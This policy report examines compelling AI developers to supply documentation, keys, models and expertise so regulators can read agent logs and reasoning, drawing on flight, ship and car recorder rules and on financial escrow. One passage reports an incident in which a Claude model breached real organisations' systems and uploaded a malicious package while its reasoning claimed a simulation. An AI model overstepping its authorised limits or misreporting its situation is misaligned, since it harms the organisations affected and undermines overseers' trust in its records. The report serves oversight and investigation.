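# Compelling AI developers to provide the means to decode their systems' records

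## AI records and what it takes to read them

Regulators in many industries can order a company to hand over its records. For AI systems that power may not be enough, because a regulator can hold a complete record and still be unable to read it. Suppose a bank customer lets an AI agent (a language model connected to software tools so that it can carry out tasks) pay bills. The agent sends money to the wrong account, and the regulator obtains its complete log. Every line has a timestamp, an event code and some identifiers. One line records the payment and gives "in-3" as the source of the account number, but nothing in the file links in-3 to any document or message. The log contains the model's reasoning only in encrypted form. The model runs on its developer's computers, and the regulator has no copy.

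The regulator lacks the means to turn stored records into something an investigator can understand. Whether the law should make the developer (the company that trains and controls the model) supply those means depends on what the records contain and what is needed to read each kind.

### What an AI system stores

The event log is the layer most like ordinary software. It lists what the program did and when, largely in codes. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines the traces left on disk by OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people install on their own machines. OpenClaw's event logs mark the start and end of each tool use, and the program deletes log files older than 24 hours. Investigators also want to know which account or credential the agent used for each call. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that this helps to distinguish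 poor identity management from a circumvented access control.

Transcripts record the user's requests, the model's replies, and each tool call with its arguments and result. Gruber and Hilgert found them the richest source in OpenClaw, and mostly legible, because each tool call has an identifier that also appears in the entry for its result. But transcripts omit the full input to the model. OpenClaw assembles this input before each call from the conversation, memory files, settings and tool descriptions, and does not keep it.

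Reasoning text, also called the chain of thought, is the working that a model writes out before its answer. Agent software can store only the reasoning text that the model's provider sends. Some models return the full text, but Gruber and Hilgert report that for current Claude and Gemini models the provider sends a summary and an encrypted version. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) tested one example of each of six formats in which vendors record agent activity, using a program that checks what an investigator could recover. The agent's action was recoverable in all six formats and the model's reasoning in none. The test was small and used hand-made examples. The program also classifies model reasoning as "opaque" for every format, so the result on reasoning partly reflects the test's definitions.

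The records also include the saved model version and its settings. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an incident investigator needs and marks some items as useful mainly for reconstructing an incident: the model version, the random seed, the temperature (a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is) and access to the model. An investigator who reruns the agent on a later version is testing a different system.

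### Weights and activations

A saved model version consists mostly of weights, the numbers learned in training. A language model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers and passes the list through many layers of arithmetic. In each layer, simple units multiply the incoming numbers by weights and add up the results. For example, a unit with weights 0.5 and −2 that receives the numbers 3 and 1 computes 0.5 × 3 + (−2) × 1 = −0.5. If it receives 3 and 0, it computes 1.5. Results like these, usually after one more simple operation, are the model's activations. They change with each input, while the weights stay the same. A large model has billions of weights or more and computes millions of activations for each word it processes. The final layer produces a score for every possible next word.

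Developers design a training procedure that adjusts the weights, rather than choosing each weight themselves. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". So no one, including the developer, has a code table for these numbers, and researchers can so far interpret them only in part.

Developers do not normally store activations because there are too many, but they can recompute them by replay, which means running the saved model version again on the logged inputs. Replay requires the weights, the software, suitable hardware and the exact text the model processed. That text includes the model's own reasoning, since each word a model writes becomes part of the input for the next. A log with encrypted reasoning is therefore not enough for an exact replay.

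Giving the agent the same task again may produce behaviour that never occurred in the incident. Gruber and Hilgert fixed every condition they could, but OpenClaw still behaved differently between runs. When asked for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file.

### Six means of reading

An investigator may need any of six things. Format documentation explains what each field or code in a record stands for. Software extracts the record and displays it in usable form. Keys decrypt whatever the developer has encrypted. The model, with enough computing power to run it, allows replay and further tests. Expertise comes from people who know the system and can say what a given tool or setting does. Interpretation methods are research techniques for working out what a model represents and does from its internals (its weights and activations).

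| Layer of record | What it takes to read |
|---|---|
| Event logs | Format documentation, including any table that links identifiers to records; software if the file format is proprietary |
| Transcripts and tool calls | Often readable as they stand; software and computing power for large volumes; expertise on the tools |
| Reasoning text | Keys, if the developer has encrypted it; expertise in judging how far to trust it |
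| Saved model versions and settings | Software, computing power and expertise to run them |
| Activations, recomputed by replay | The saved model and everything needed to run it, plus interpretation methods |

Volume alone can make plain text hard to read. In September 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The company searched about 481 million transcripts for further cases. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, which a Claude model then reviewed.

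One of the four incidents also shows how much the interpretation of a record can depend on the means available to analyse it. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository and repeatedly wrote in its reasoning text that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic had largely taken such statements at face value and called the incidents closer to operational failures. It then re-examined the records using the model itself. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each tool output in isolation, judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also reran the model from chosen points in the log with edited evidence and applied interpretability tools to its activations. It concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task.

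The activation tools gave only weak support for this, and Anthropic places more trust in reasoning text and the model's answers to follow-up questions. Still, an investigator with only the transcripts could have doubted the July reading but could not have run any of these tests.

### Four duties and three hard cases

The law could impose four different duties on a developer. A duty to produce requires the developer to hand over a record as it is. A duty to translate requires it to put an existing record into usable form or supply the means of doing so. A duty to explain requires it to say how the system works or why it behaved as it did. A duty to build requires it to create a means of reading that does not yet exist.

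A developer can satisfy a duty to produce by handing over a log full of undocumented codes, but translating the log means also supplying the table that explains them. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how much such a table matters. They used 64 cases from agents working in a simulated bank and asked language models to work out which earlier record the agent had cited as the source of, say, an account number. In 28 cases the answer depended on a table linking identifiers, such as in-3, to records, which the researchers withheld. One of the models, Claude Sonnet, made an unsupported claim in 26 of the 28, and 22 of those claims happened to match the full record. This result is awkward for investigators because most of the guesses were right, even though the evidence the model had supported none of them.

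The table in that experiment applied to a single run of the agent, so a general manual for the log format would not have replaced it. If the developer kept the table, an order to translate covers it, and an order to produce might too if the regulator knows to ask for it by name. If the meaning of a code survives only in the program's source code, engineers can still write it down, though this kind of translation takes more work. If nobody saved the link between an identifier and its record, a later order may come too late, and the law would have needed to require the developer to keep the table.

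Encrypted reasoning text looks more forbidding, but it is easier to decide which legal duty applies to it. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's customer documentation, the customer receives a summary or an empty field, along with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning that Anthropic's server can decrypt. A deployer (the organisation that uses the model in its own work or product) could therefore hand over everything it holds and the full reasoning would still be unreadable. Because the developer can decrypt the text without adding to its content, this is a clear case for a duty to translate. The developer could surrender the key or, less drastically, decrypt the relevant passages and hand over the text. A duty to explain would require more, because decryption only shows the regulator what the model wrote, and the Mythos 5 incident is a reason not to assume that this is why the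 model acted.

For activations, the duties to produce, translate, explain and build require completely different things. A developer can produce the saved model, and it can translate in a limited sense by replaying the incident and running whatever interpretability tools it has. If the regulator then asks what the activations meant at the moment of the payment, a duty to explain would require the developer's best account, including its uncertainties. A duty to build would require research that the developer cannot promise will succeed. Calling both "decoding" hides this difference, because the word suggests that someone already knows how to read the activations.

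### The argument for compulsion

The case for making developers supply the means of reading rests on four premises:

1. Enforcement needs readable records.
2. Some records are unreadable without particular means.
3. Only the developer has those means.
4. Supplying the means costs less than going without them.

If all four conditions hold for a given record, compulsion looks reasonable. They may well hold for one layer and fail for another, so it makes little sense to accept or reject the argument for all AI records at once.

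The premise about enforcement would fail if a regulator could enforce the law from outcomes alone. In the bank example, it may be enough to show that the money went to the wrong account without the customer's authority, and the agent's action is the only thing Solozobov found recoverable in every format. A rule that makes a company pay for the loss whatever the cause can be enforced without reasoning text. Readable records matter more where the law depends on cause, knowledge or precaution, or where the regulator wants to prevent a repeat.

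Investigators can sometimes read the records without the developer's help, which would defeat the claim that the records are unreadable. Gruber and Hilgert worked out OpenClaw's formats by reading its public source code and comparing disk images from before and after each action, and they released a tool that extracts the traces. This is much harder when the source code is secret, and these methods cannot decrypt properly encrypted text.

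Someone other than the developer may have the means to decode an AI system's records. A deployer may hold the documentation for its own tools, and anyone with the hardware can run a model whose weights are public. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes deployments in which several vendors each hold only part of a trace, so an order against the developer alone would recover only part of it. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) identifies seven asymmetries between the parties to AI lawsuits and argues that one form of access can often substitute for another. For example, good documentation and enough computing power to run systematic tests may partly make up for limited access to the model.

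The means to decode a record may not exist, as with a full interpretation of activations. In that case, the argument does not support a duty to build them. That duty would need the separate premise that the developer could build them at a tolerable cost and is the right party to bear it.

The premise about harm is the hardest to settle in the abstract. The developer's help takes up engineers' time, puts trade secrets and other customers' privacy at risk, and creates a danger that someone steals a copy of the weights. Without that help, nobody can explain some incidents, which may therefore recur. The premise fails if even the least intrusive help that would answer the regulator's question does more harm than leaving the question open.

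The security risk to a developer depends on the form its help takes. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes an arrangement in which auditors can run any analysis they like on a model but cannot copy its weights. Ezell and colleagues suggest on-site access with technical support for incidents severe enough to justify it. Neither arrangement requires the developer to hand over a copy of the model, which removes much of the security risk, but staff and computing time still cost money.

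## Documentation and software for reading flight, ship and car recorders

Accident investigators had to deal with complete but unreadable records long before there were AI agents. A flight recorder's data can survive a crash intact, but investigators can't interpret it without a description of its format. Transport regulators have tried three remedies, all of which require the means of decoding to be provided before an accident happens. Airlines must keep the format documentation, ship recorders must come with playback software for investigators, and car manufacturers in the US market must make sure that a reading tool is on sale.

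### How a flight recorder stores a value

A digital flight recorder stores measurements, such as airspeed, and on/off states, such as whether the landing gear is down. The aircraft's flight data acquisition unit collects these readings, turns them into binary numbers and sends them to the recorder in one continuous stream. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's guide *Approval, Operational Serviceability and Readout of Aircraft Flight Recorders* (2023) describes the usual arrangement. The stream is divided into four-second frames, each with four one-second subframes. In the basic layout, a subframe holds 64 "words" of 12 bits. The first word of each subframe is a fixed pattern that lets the analyst find the start, which leaves 252 words, or 3,024 bits, for data in each frame.

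Nothing in those bits identifies them as airspeed or oil temperature. To find the airspeed, an analyst has to know which subframe, which word and which bits of the word hold it. The analyst then has a whole number, or count, and needs a formula to convert it into knots. In March 1991 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, wrote to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, because investigators often lacked this information. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1991) gives the general form of the formula:

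Y = A₀ + A₁X + A₂X² + A₃X³

Here X is the count, Y is the value in engineering units such as knots or feet, and the four As are constants that depend on the equipment.

Suppose a recorder stores airspeed at 0.25 knots per count. Then A₁ is 0.25 and the other constants are zero. The 12 bits 001001011000 are the number 600, so the airspeed was 0.25 × 600 = 150 knots. An analyst who uses 0.5 as the coefficient gets 300 knots, which is fairly easy to catch because airliners don't go that fast on a runway. A coefficient of 0.26 gives 156 knots, which looks reasonable. The squared and cubed terms matter for sensors whose output does not rise in a straight line. If A₂ should have been 0.00002 and the analyst leaves it out, the result for the same count is 7.2 knots too low.

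Mistakes about the layout are just as damaging. In a sample document that the CAA reproduces, the airspeed occupies only bits 2 to 12, because the lowest bit shows whether the reading is valid. An analyst who wrongly applied that layout to the invented recorder would read 300 instead of 600 and report 75 knots. The same sample splits altitude across two words, one coarse and one fine. In its worked example, the coarse word contributes 8,192 feet and the fine word 2,832 feet, and subtracting a fixed offset of 1,024 feet gives 10,000 feet. An analyst who did not know about the coarse word would report 1,808 feet.

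Decoding on/off states and modes requires a table instead of a formula. The FAA's *Airworthiness and Operational Approval of Digital Flight Data Recorder Systems* (2010) gives an example in which seven bits store the autopilot's throttle mode, with 1100000 for "off", 1100001 for "retard" and 1100010 for "clamp". As with the code in-3 in the bank agent's log, a reader can't interpret these patterns without the table.

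### The NTSB's letter of March 1991

In the early 1970s, US rules required digital recorders on only three types of aircraft, the Boeing 747, the Lockheed L-1011 and the McDonnell Douglas DC-10. The NTSB collected the documentation for all of them and kept its own computer files. By 1991 more than 250 data layouts were in use, and they often differed between two aircraft of the same model. Airlines also changed the layout after delivery, so the aircraft manufacturer's documents could be wrong for a particular aircraft. The NTSB concluded that no single organisation could keep files on every layout and that it had to rely on the airlines. Many airlines did not keep enough detail to respond quickly after an accident.

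The most instructive case in the letter is USAir flight 5050. On September 20, 1989, a Boeing 737-400 ran off the end of a runway at La Guardia Airport in New York after the crew rejected a takeoff, and two passengers died. The NTSB asked USAir for the list of recorded parameters and the conversion formulas. USAir did not have them readily available because it read its recorders with an automated process developed by Loral Fairchild, the recorder's manufacturer. Loral Fairchild supplied a partial list, which the manufacturer of the acquisition unit confirmed. The NTSB then produced preliminary data and distributed them to the parties to the investigation.

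Five days after the accident, the NTSB received comprehensive documentation from the acquisition unit's manufacturer. When the NTSB converted the data again, key parameters came out differently, because Loral Fairchild had worked from the initial design specification and the engineers had not built to it. Nearly five weeks after the accident, Boeing told the NTSB that the recorder had also stored two parameters significant to the investigation, "autopilot off" and "takeoff go around" (an engine power mode). Neither Boeing's investigators nor the NTSB's had had a complete list of parameters readily available.

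This is worse than a delay, because the data looked good enough to send out after one company had supplied a description of the format and a second had confirmed it. An AI developer's log documentation could fail in the same way if engineers wrote it for an early version of the software and did not update it after making changes. The case also suggests that one company may not hold everything needed to read a recorder. The recorder's manufacturer, the acquisition unit's manufacturer and Boeing each had part of what was needed, and the airline had a working tool but could not pass on the knowledge built into it.

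The other cases mostly involved delays. In December 1986, the pilot of a Simmons Airlines ATR-42 briefly lost control while approaching Detroit in icing conditions, and the FAA prohibited flights into forecast icing until it knew more about the aircraft's airworthiness. The recorder data suggested that the problem was how the airline had operated the aircraft, not its airworthiness. But the analysis took several extra days because the manufacturer had to assemble the documentation and carry it by hand from France. The NTSB thought the restriction might have been avoidable. Investigators again waited several days in November 1990, after a stabilizer jammed on a USAir Fokker near Atlanta. When a Boeing 737 leased by Philippine Airlines exploded and burned at Manila in May 1990, the airline had no documentation, and the aircraft manufacturer's documentation was wrong for the recorder system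 on board.

The NTSB picked these cases to support a request and did not report how many investigations went smoothly, so the cases cannot show how common the problem was. Investigators eventually got the documentation in every case, but a delay of a few days can matter because early data help them decide which witnesses to interview and which wreckage to document before the evidence disappears.

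The NTSB recommended that aircraft records include, for each parameter, its word, bits and subframe; its range; its sign convention (for example, whether a positive number means a control surface's trailing edge is up); the sensor type; the accuracy limits; and the conversion formula. For parameters that the general formula does not fit, the records would include enough sample readings to construct a conversion. The NTSB also recommended that every airline keep this information in one common format.

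Both recommendations put the burden on operators, since only the operator knows what it has changed. With AI agents, the deployer is often in the airline's position, because it adds its own tools and settings. The NTSB also noted that the FAA already required operators to keep such documentation and that some were not complying, so part of the problem was enforcement, which a better format does not fix.

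### A common format for the documentation

By 2010 the FAA was asking for most of what the NTSB had wanted. The FAA's guidance describes one acceptable way of complying with the recorder rules, but is not itself a regulation. An appendix lists what operators must give NTSB investigators: the location of each parameter, the conversion formula, the tables for on/off states and a dictionary of any abbreviations. The rule the NTSB had quoted in 1991 required a match between the recorder and the pilot's instruments only for airspeed, altitude and heading. The FAA now also cites an operating rule under which the installer must establish the relation between recorded and measured values for all mandatory parameters.

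The FAA prefers recorder documentation to follow ARINC 647A, an electronic standard from the aviation company ARINC. It replaced an earlier electronic format, which the FAA still accepts. The standard sets how a recorder's data is described, but each aircraft can still record different data in its own layout. For AI logs too, a common way of describing them may be easier to agree on than a common layout, because products differ and change quickly.

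The guidance includes a check on the documentation. The installer sets a sensor to known values, notes the counts that the recorder stores, converts them with the formula and compares the results with the known values. A straight-line formula needs at least three points, and the correlation coefficient between known and converted values must be at least 0.99. The correlation alone would not reveal the wrong coefficient in the invented example, because it is still 1 if every converted value is twice the true one. The error would show in the table and graph of the two sets of values, which the FAA also wants.

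If the documentation is missing, the FAA expects the operator to recreate it from the software that converts the data or, failing that, by testing the aircraft. A technician sets each parameter to known values across its range, notes what the recorder stores for each, and plots the stored values against the known ones. In this report's terms, this is a duty to build, but an unusually mild one, because the method is almost certain to work. Engineers decided what each bit would represent and the sensors are available to test, neither of which is true of a language model's activations.

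Before an aircraft gets its certificate of airworthiness in the UK, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) expects the operator to show that it has the layout document, the conversion data and a procedure for passing both to whoever reads the recorder. This requirement was evidently not enough, because British accident investigators recommended in 2011 that the CAA make sure operators held and maintained the documentation. They had made a related recommendation in the 1990s.

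Routine use helps expose missing documents before an accident. The FAA recommends that operators download and check recorder data at least every 18 months. But USAir read its own recorders through an automated process, so it never needed the documentation. British investigators' solution was for every readout report to name the layout document and version used. A regulator could ask the same of an AI developer's log viewer, so that each translated log names the specification used to translate it.

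### Playback software for ships

Ships carry voyage data recorders, which store the ship's position and speed, radar images, sound from the bridge and other data. Under 2012 performance standards (resolution MSC.333(90)) from the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, the manufacturer must supply each installation with software that lets investigators download the data to an ordinary laptop and play them back. The software, its instructions and any unusual connecting parts stay in the recorder's main unit on board. If the recorder stores data in a proprietary format, there must also be software that converts them into open industry formats.

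Investigators with this kit can start work without contacting the manufacturer or knowing which bits hold the ship's speed. But they have to trust the manufacturer's conversion. A program built on a wrong specification, like the one in Loral Fairchild's information, would display wrong values as clearly as right ones. The software can also be lost if the ship sinks, because the kit is kept in the main unit, and an old program may not run on a new laptop.

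The conversion requirement seems to me the more valuable half of the rule, because data in an open format works with any analysis software and will outlast the manufacturer's program.

### A reading tool on the market for cars

Almost all new cars in the US have an event data recorder, which saves a short stretch of data around a crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has standardised these recorders since 2006 in a regulation known as Part 563. Under 49 CFR 563.12, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Data retrieval tools*, the manufacturer must ensure "by licensing agreement or other means" that a tool for retrieving the data is commercially available no later than 90 days after the first sale of the vehicle.

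The car rule gives access to far more people than the aviation and shipping rules do. Police, insurers and an injured person's expert can all buy the tool and use it without the manufacturer's cooperation in the particular case. The manufacturer can license another company to build the tool. The rule sets no maximum price, so the cost falls on buyers. Owning the tool does not give anyone a right to the data. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data belong to the car's owner or lessee, and other people need consent, a court order or another legal exception.

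The rule requires the tool to retrieve only the data "required by this part". NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) explains that every recorder under the regulation must store 15 data elements, and that a second list applies only under certain conditions, chiefly if the manufacturer chooses to record the item. The regulation covers only light vehicles that the manufacturer has chosen to equip with a recorder, although NHTSA estimates that 99.5% of model year 2021 light vehicles had one that complied.

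Many car recorders store more data than the regulatory lists include. General Motors told NHTSA that its latest recorder handled 46 pre-crash data elements, whereas Part 563 sets a pre-crash recording period for seven. Some 2021 cars also recorded the status of adaptive cruise control, automatic emergency braking or lane departure warning, none of which was on the lists. A commercial tool may be able to read this additional data, but the law does not require it to.

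The 2024 amendment requires recorders to save 20 seconds of the seven timed elements, which include speed, braking and steering, before a crash instead of five. They must also take ten samples a second instead of two, which raises the total for each element from 11 samples to 201. Many commenters wanted NHTSA to add data from driver-assistance and automated driving systems. NHTSA agreed that more data elements might help investigators but considered the matter outside the amendment's scope.

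The new requirements have not yet taken effect. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a rule issued in May 2026, postponed the original compliance date of September 1, 2027. A manufacturer must now bring 25% of its recorder-equipped vehicles into compliance from September 2028, 50% from September 2029, 75% from September 2030 and all of them from September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032, and companies that alter vehicles or build them in stages have until 2033. Most manufacturers will therefore not have to comply in full until nearly 16 years after Congress ordered this work in December 2015. NHTSA estimates the cost at only $0.87 to $2.20 per recorder. The industry objected mainly to redesigning hardware in the middle of a model's production run.

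Part 563 applies only to vehicles with a recorder, so a manufacturer can escape it by switching the recorder off. In 2024 NHTSA wrote that it did not share the concern that manufacturers would do so, but in 2026 it gave this risk as a reason for phasing the requirements in. An AI law that made companies supply the means of reading whatever logs they keep would create the same incentive to keep fewer logs, so it would need a separate requirement to keep them.

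### UN rules on data storage for automated driving

The event data recorders that Part 563 requires show how a car moved, but not whether a person or software was driving it. Regulators have therefore developed a separate data storage system for automated vehicles, which stores timestamped flags that distinguish human from machine operation. In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for automated driving systems that require this storage. UN News (2026) reports that safety-relevant data must be "recorded and available for oversight". The rules became UN Regulation No. 185, which covers vehicles including cars, buses and trucks, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the working group on recorders had agreed to require images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. An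 investigator who can open the image file does not need a table of codes to interpret it.

The word "available" leaves open who must supply the means of reading the data. A paper from OICA, the carmakers' international association, raised a similar problem with an earlier UN regulation on automated lane keeping. *National/Regional DSSAD requirements and need for harmonization* (2022) pointed out the lack of common requirements on data availability, access and retrieval. Governments agreed that vehicles must store the data before they had settled how outsiders would read them. In May 2026, a month before the new rules were adopted, the working group was still planning a guidance document on access and on the phrase "readily accessible", according to its meeting notes on GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

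The US has no equivalent requirement. In the 2026 rulemaking, an engineering group asked NHTSA to adopt an existing standard for this kind of storage, which would lock the data with encrypted keys while keeping the data accessible to the owner and to people with a legal exception. NHTSA declined because the request went beyond its published proposal. The agency is taking part in UN negotiations on a global technical regulation, and if the US votes for one, NHTSA would have to start a separate rulemaking.

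### Two Tesla crashes

Investigators depend on the manufacturer to read records that fall outside the car rule. On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, turned on struck a truck's trailer near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. The car had stored data on 53 variables, but no commercial tool could read them, so the NTSB's investigators had to rely on Tesla to convert the data with its proprietary software.

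An investigator in that position can compare the results with the physical evidence but cannot check the conversion. USAir 5050 shows that a manufacturer can supply wrong information in good faith, and in this case the company converting the data also had an interest in the outcome. After the investigation, the NTSB recommended that data from automated control systems be readily available to its investigators and to NHTSA.

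In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the difficulty was finding the record. The case arose from a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, in which a Model S on Autopilot killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. After the crash, the car sent a package of data, called a collision snapshot, to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. Tesla said it could not find the snapshot. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that a specialist working for the plaintiffs had recovered the data from the car's Autopilot computer, and that Tesla then located the snapshot on its servers. That same month, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and returned a verdict of about $243 million against the company, which said it would appeal.

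The recovery shows that outsiders can sometimes read a system's records without the developer's help. But the specialist could do this only because the car's computer still existed and the plaintiffs' side could examine it. When an AI model runs on its developer's servers, an injured customer has no such device to examine and must rely on discovery, the court procedure for obtaining evidence from an opponent.

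Part 563 would still not require a tool for such data, because NHTSA has left driver assistance off its lists. The UN storage rule would also not cover these drivers' use of Autopilot, because the rule applies to automated driving systems and Autopilot required the driver to supervise.

### Comparing the three models

| Model | Who can read | Who pays | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation (aircraft) | Investigators, and anyone else with the documents and trained analysts | The operator keeps the documents current; the reader pays for analysis | Changes that nobody documented; errors in the specification |
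| Tool for investigators (ships) | Investigators with access to the recorder | The manufacturer, which can pass the cost on to the shipowner | Private parties without the kit; independent checks on the conversion |
| Tool on the market (cars) | Anyone who buys the tool and has a legal right to the data | The buyer | Data not on the regulator's lists; vehicles without a recorder |

For an AI agent's event log, documentation looks like the best starting point. It costs little to hand over, it reveals less than source code would, and a second analyst can use it to check the first one's work. But somebody has to do the analysis, and a small regulator may not have the staff. Playback software solves that problem but hides mistakes in how it converts the data. A developer could supply both at modest extra cost, since it presumably needs the documentation to write the software.

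The practice of selling a decoding tool on the open market is harder to apply to AI. Such a tool would help people like the plaintiffs in *Benavides*, who cannot count on a regulator taking up their case. But a car's crash data cover a few seconds of driving, while an agent's logs may contain months of private correspondence, and a public tool would make stolen logs easier to read. Selling the public a tool that decrypts encrypted reasoning text would also defeat the purpose of the encryption.

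The timing would also have to change. Ninety days is a short wait for a car that will be on the road for 15 years, but an AI developer may change its log format several times in that period. A more suitable rule would require the developer to save the documentation with each version of the software on the day that version goes into use, and to keep it as long as anyone keeps the logs.

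## Escrow of file formats and source code

If only the developer holds a log format's documentation, regulators can lose access to it. The developer may go bankrupt, refuse to cooperate or rewrite the documents after an incident. Escrow guards against this by placing a copy with someone else in advance.

### How escrow works

In an escrow arrangement, a depositor gives material to an agent, who stores it and releases it to a beneficiary if a stated event occurs. Suppose a hospital depends on payroll software from a small company. The company deposits its source code (the program as its engineers wrote it, which other programmers can read and repair) with an agent, and the contract gives the hospital the code if the company closes. For an AI system's logs, the developer would be the depositor and the regulator the beneficiary. The deposit could be as small as a table of event codes.

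The release conditions need to be events the escrow agent can confirm, such as a bankruptcy filing or a signed order from the regulator. If the condition is that the developer "has failed to cooperate", the agent has to settle a dispute before releasing anything.

Someone also has to verify the deposit, or nobody may notice a missing file until they need it. The weakest check is to confirm that the files open. A much better one is for the escrow agent's engineers to get the software running from the deposited material alone. For a log format, they could decode a sample log and compare the result with events they know took place, much as the FAA has installers compare converted flight data with known sensor values.

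### Stockbrokers' records

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, to preserve records. An amendment, SEC (1997), let them keep these records on electronic media such as optical disks. Among other conditions, each firm had to either keep current, and promptly supply on request, all the information needed to access its records, or place in escrow, and keep current, the file formats, the format of every type of field, the source code and the accompanying documentation.

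The SEC had three situations in mind: the firm has closed, it refuses to cooperate with investigators, or it has indexed its disks badly. But the rule did not state release conditions, set standards for the agent or require anyone to test the deposit.

A firm that kept any records only in electronic form also needed a third party with access to them. The third party promised to give regulators the information they needed to download the records, and to download them itself if the firm didn't. The securities industry's trade association thought this duplicated the escrow condition. The SEC disagreed, describing the third party as a back-up. An escrow agent only hands over instructions, and a regulator with few engineers may need someone to download the records for it.

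In 2019 the SEC copied the escrow option into a new rule for dealers in security-based swaps, a type of derivative. The SEC left out the third party after commenters warned that giving outsiders access to record systems and client information "needlessly exposes firms to data leakage and cybersecurity threats".

Two years later, the SEC proposed removing escrow from both rules. It said that the option assumed storage media such as optical disks, and that a third party holding the material could be a cybersecurity risk. The second reason resembles the warning about data leakage, although that warning concerned access to live systems, not deposits of file formats. The SEC did not cite any theft from an escrow agent.

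The reason about optical disks seems weak insofar as the underlying problem outlasted the disks. The same proposal noted that handing over a record in a proprietary format would be "meaningless" if regulators could not open it. The SEC's solution was to require firms to produce records in a format that common software can read.

Nobody commented on the plan to end escrow, which suggests that few firms or regulators relied on it. The SEC's proposal to replace the third party with a senior officer of the firm did draw objections. NCC Group, a security company that sold escrow services, argued that an independent route to the records gives firms a reason to cooperate. Brokers complained that a senior executive at a large firm could not be expected to know every password.

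The final rule, SEC (2022), removed escrow and let firms choose between an outside third party and a designated executive. The executive can appoint up to two officers and three specialists to help but remains responsible. The current text, in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, still requires firms to promptly supply "all information necessary to access and locate records".

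So the duty to translate remained, but the safeguard against a firm that can't or won't perform it changed. An executive's promise seems weaker than a deposit, because the executive of a bankrupt firm may have left and the executive of a defiant firm may side with it. A signed undertaking does, however, give a named person something to lose.

### The source code of trading firms

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, tried to get access to the code that makes trading decisions. *CFTC Proposes Regulations for Automated Trading* (2015), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, describes the most controversial part of the plan. Each covered automated trading firm would have to keep a repository of all its source code and open it to any CFTC or Justice Department representative on request.

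Under the CFTC's plan, the firm would keep the code itself, so the plan was not escrow. In its revised proposal of November 2016, the CFTC explained that some commenters had misread the plan as requiring firms to send all their code to the government or a central store.

Many firms objected to letting the CFTC see their source code without a subpoena. They argued that the code was valuable intellectual property and that hackers might steal it from government computers. There was much less resistance to preserving the code. One hedge fund association supported internal repositories, and another accepted a duty to keep old versions and track changes. The dispute was mainly about who could see the code and on whose authority, which an escrow contract would specify in its release conditions.

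The CFTC's revised proposal allowed access only through a subpoena or a "special call", and the commissioners themselves would have to approve either one. Staff could inspect the code at the firm's offices or on a computer with no network connection. The CFTC also added a requirement that firms keep log files and have systems to "promptly retrieve and display" them, because commenters had said that source code alone would not explain a trading problem.

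At a public roundtable, a participant from the trading firm KCG said that engineers begin such an investigation with the logs, to see whether the fault lay in the incoming data, the algorithm or a risk control that misfired. They might ask a developer to walk them through the code, but only after that. A participant from Optiver, another trading firm, said that the logs help to show whether a person, market data, a changed setting or the code itself triggered an order. Both participants had an interest in keeping their code private, but they were describing how they investigate their own failures, where they already have the code.

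The revised duty covered only logs that a firm generated in the ordinary course of business. A firm could therefore avoid it by not generating logs, just as a manufacturer can avoid the US rule on car recorders by not fitting one.

*Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (Giancarlo, 2016) still opposed the rule after the changes, repeating an earlier warning that the "now notorious" repository requirement undid any public good the rule might achieve. In June 2020 the commissioners voted three to two to drop the whole plan. CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) rules out proposals that would compel firms to divulge source code without a subpoena. It also rejects new registration requirements and detailed risk controls, so the dispute over source code was only part of the reason for the withdrawal. The withdrawal also ended the proposed duty to preserve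 code and logs for five years, which several opponents had been willing to accept in some form.

### Tax records and tax software

US tax law treats documentation and source code differently. Revenue Procedure 98-25, which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) issued in 1998, requires taxpayers who keep their books on computers to have documentation for each file, including the record layout, the definition of each field and the meaning of every code. During an audit, they must also provide the hardware, software, computer time and staff that the IRS needs to process the records. These rules create a broad duty to make records readable, without involving an escrow agent.

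Section 7612 of the Internal Revenue Code, which Congress enacted the same year, restricts summonses for the source code of accounting and tax software. The IRS can normally demand the code only if it can't reasonably check an item on a tax return from the taxpayer's records or by running the program. It must also identify the part of the code it needs and decide that this need outweighs the risk to trade secrets. These limits don't apply to investigations of tax offences or to software that a taxpayer developed mainly for internal use. If the IRS formally requests the working program and its data and doesn't get them within 180 days, it no longer has to meet the first two conditions for demanding the source code.

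An AI regulator could follow the same order: examine the logs and their documentation first, then test the model, and ask for its internals only if those steps fail. Asking for internals is harder to justify here than for tax software, because a programmer can read source code to see what rule it applies, but nobody can do that with a model's weights.
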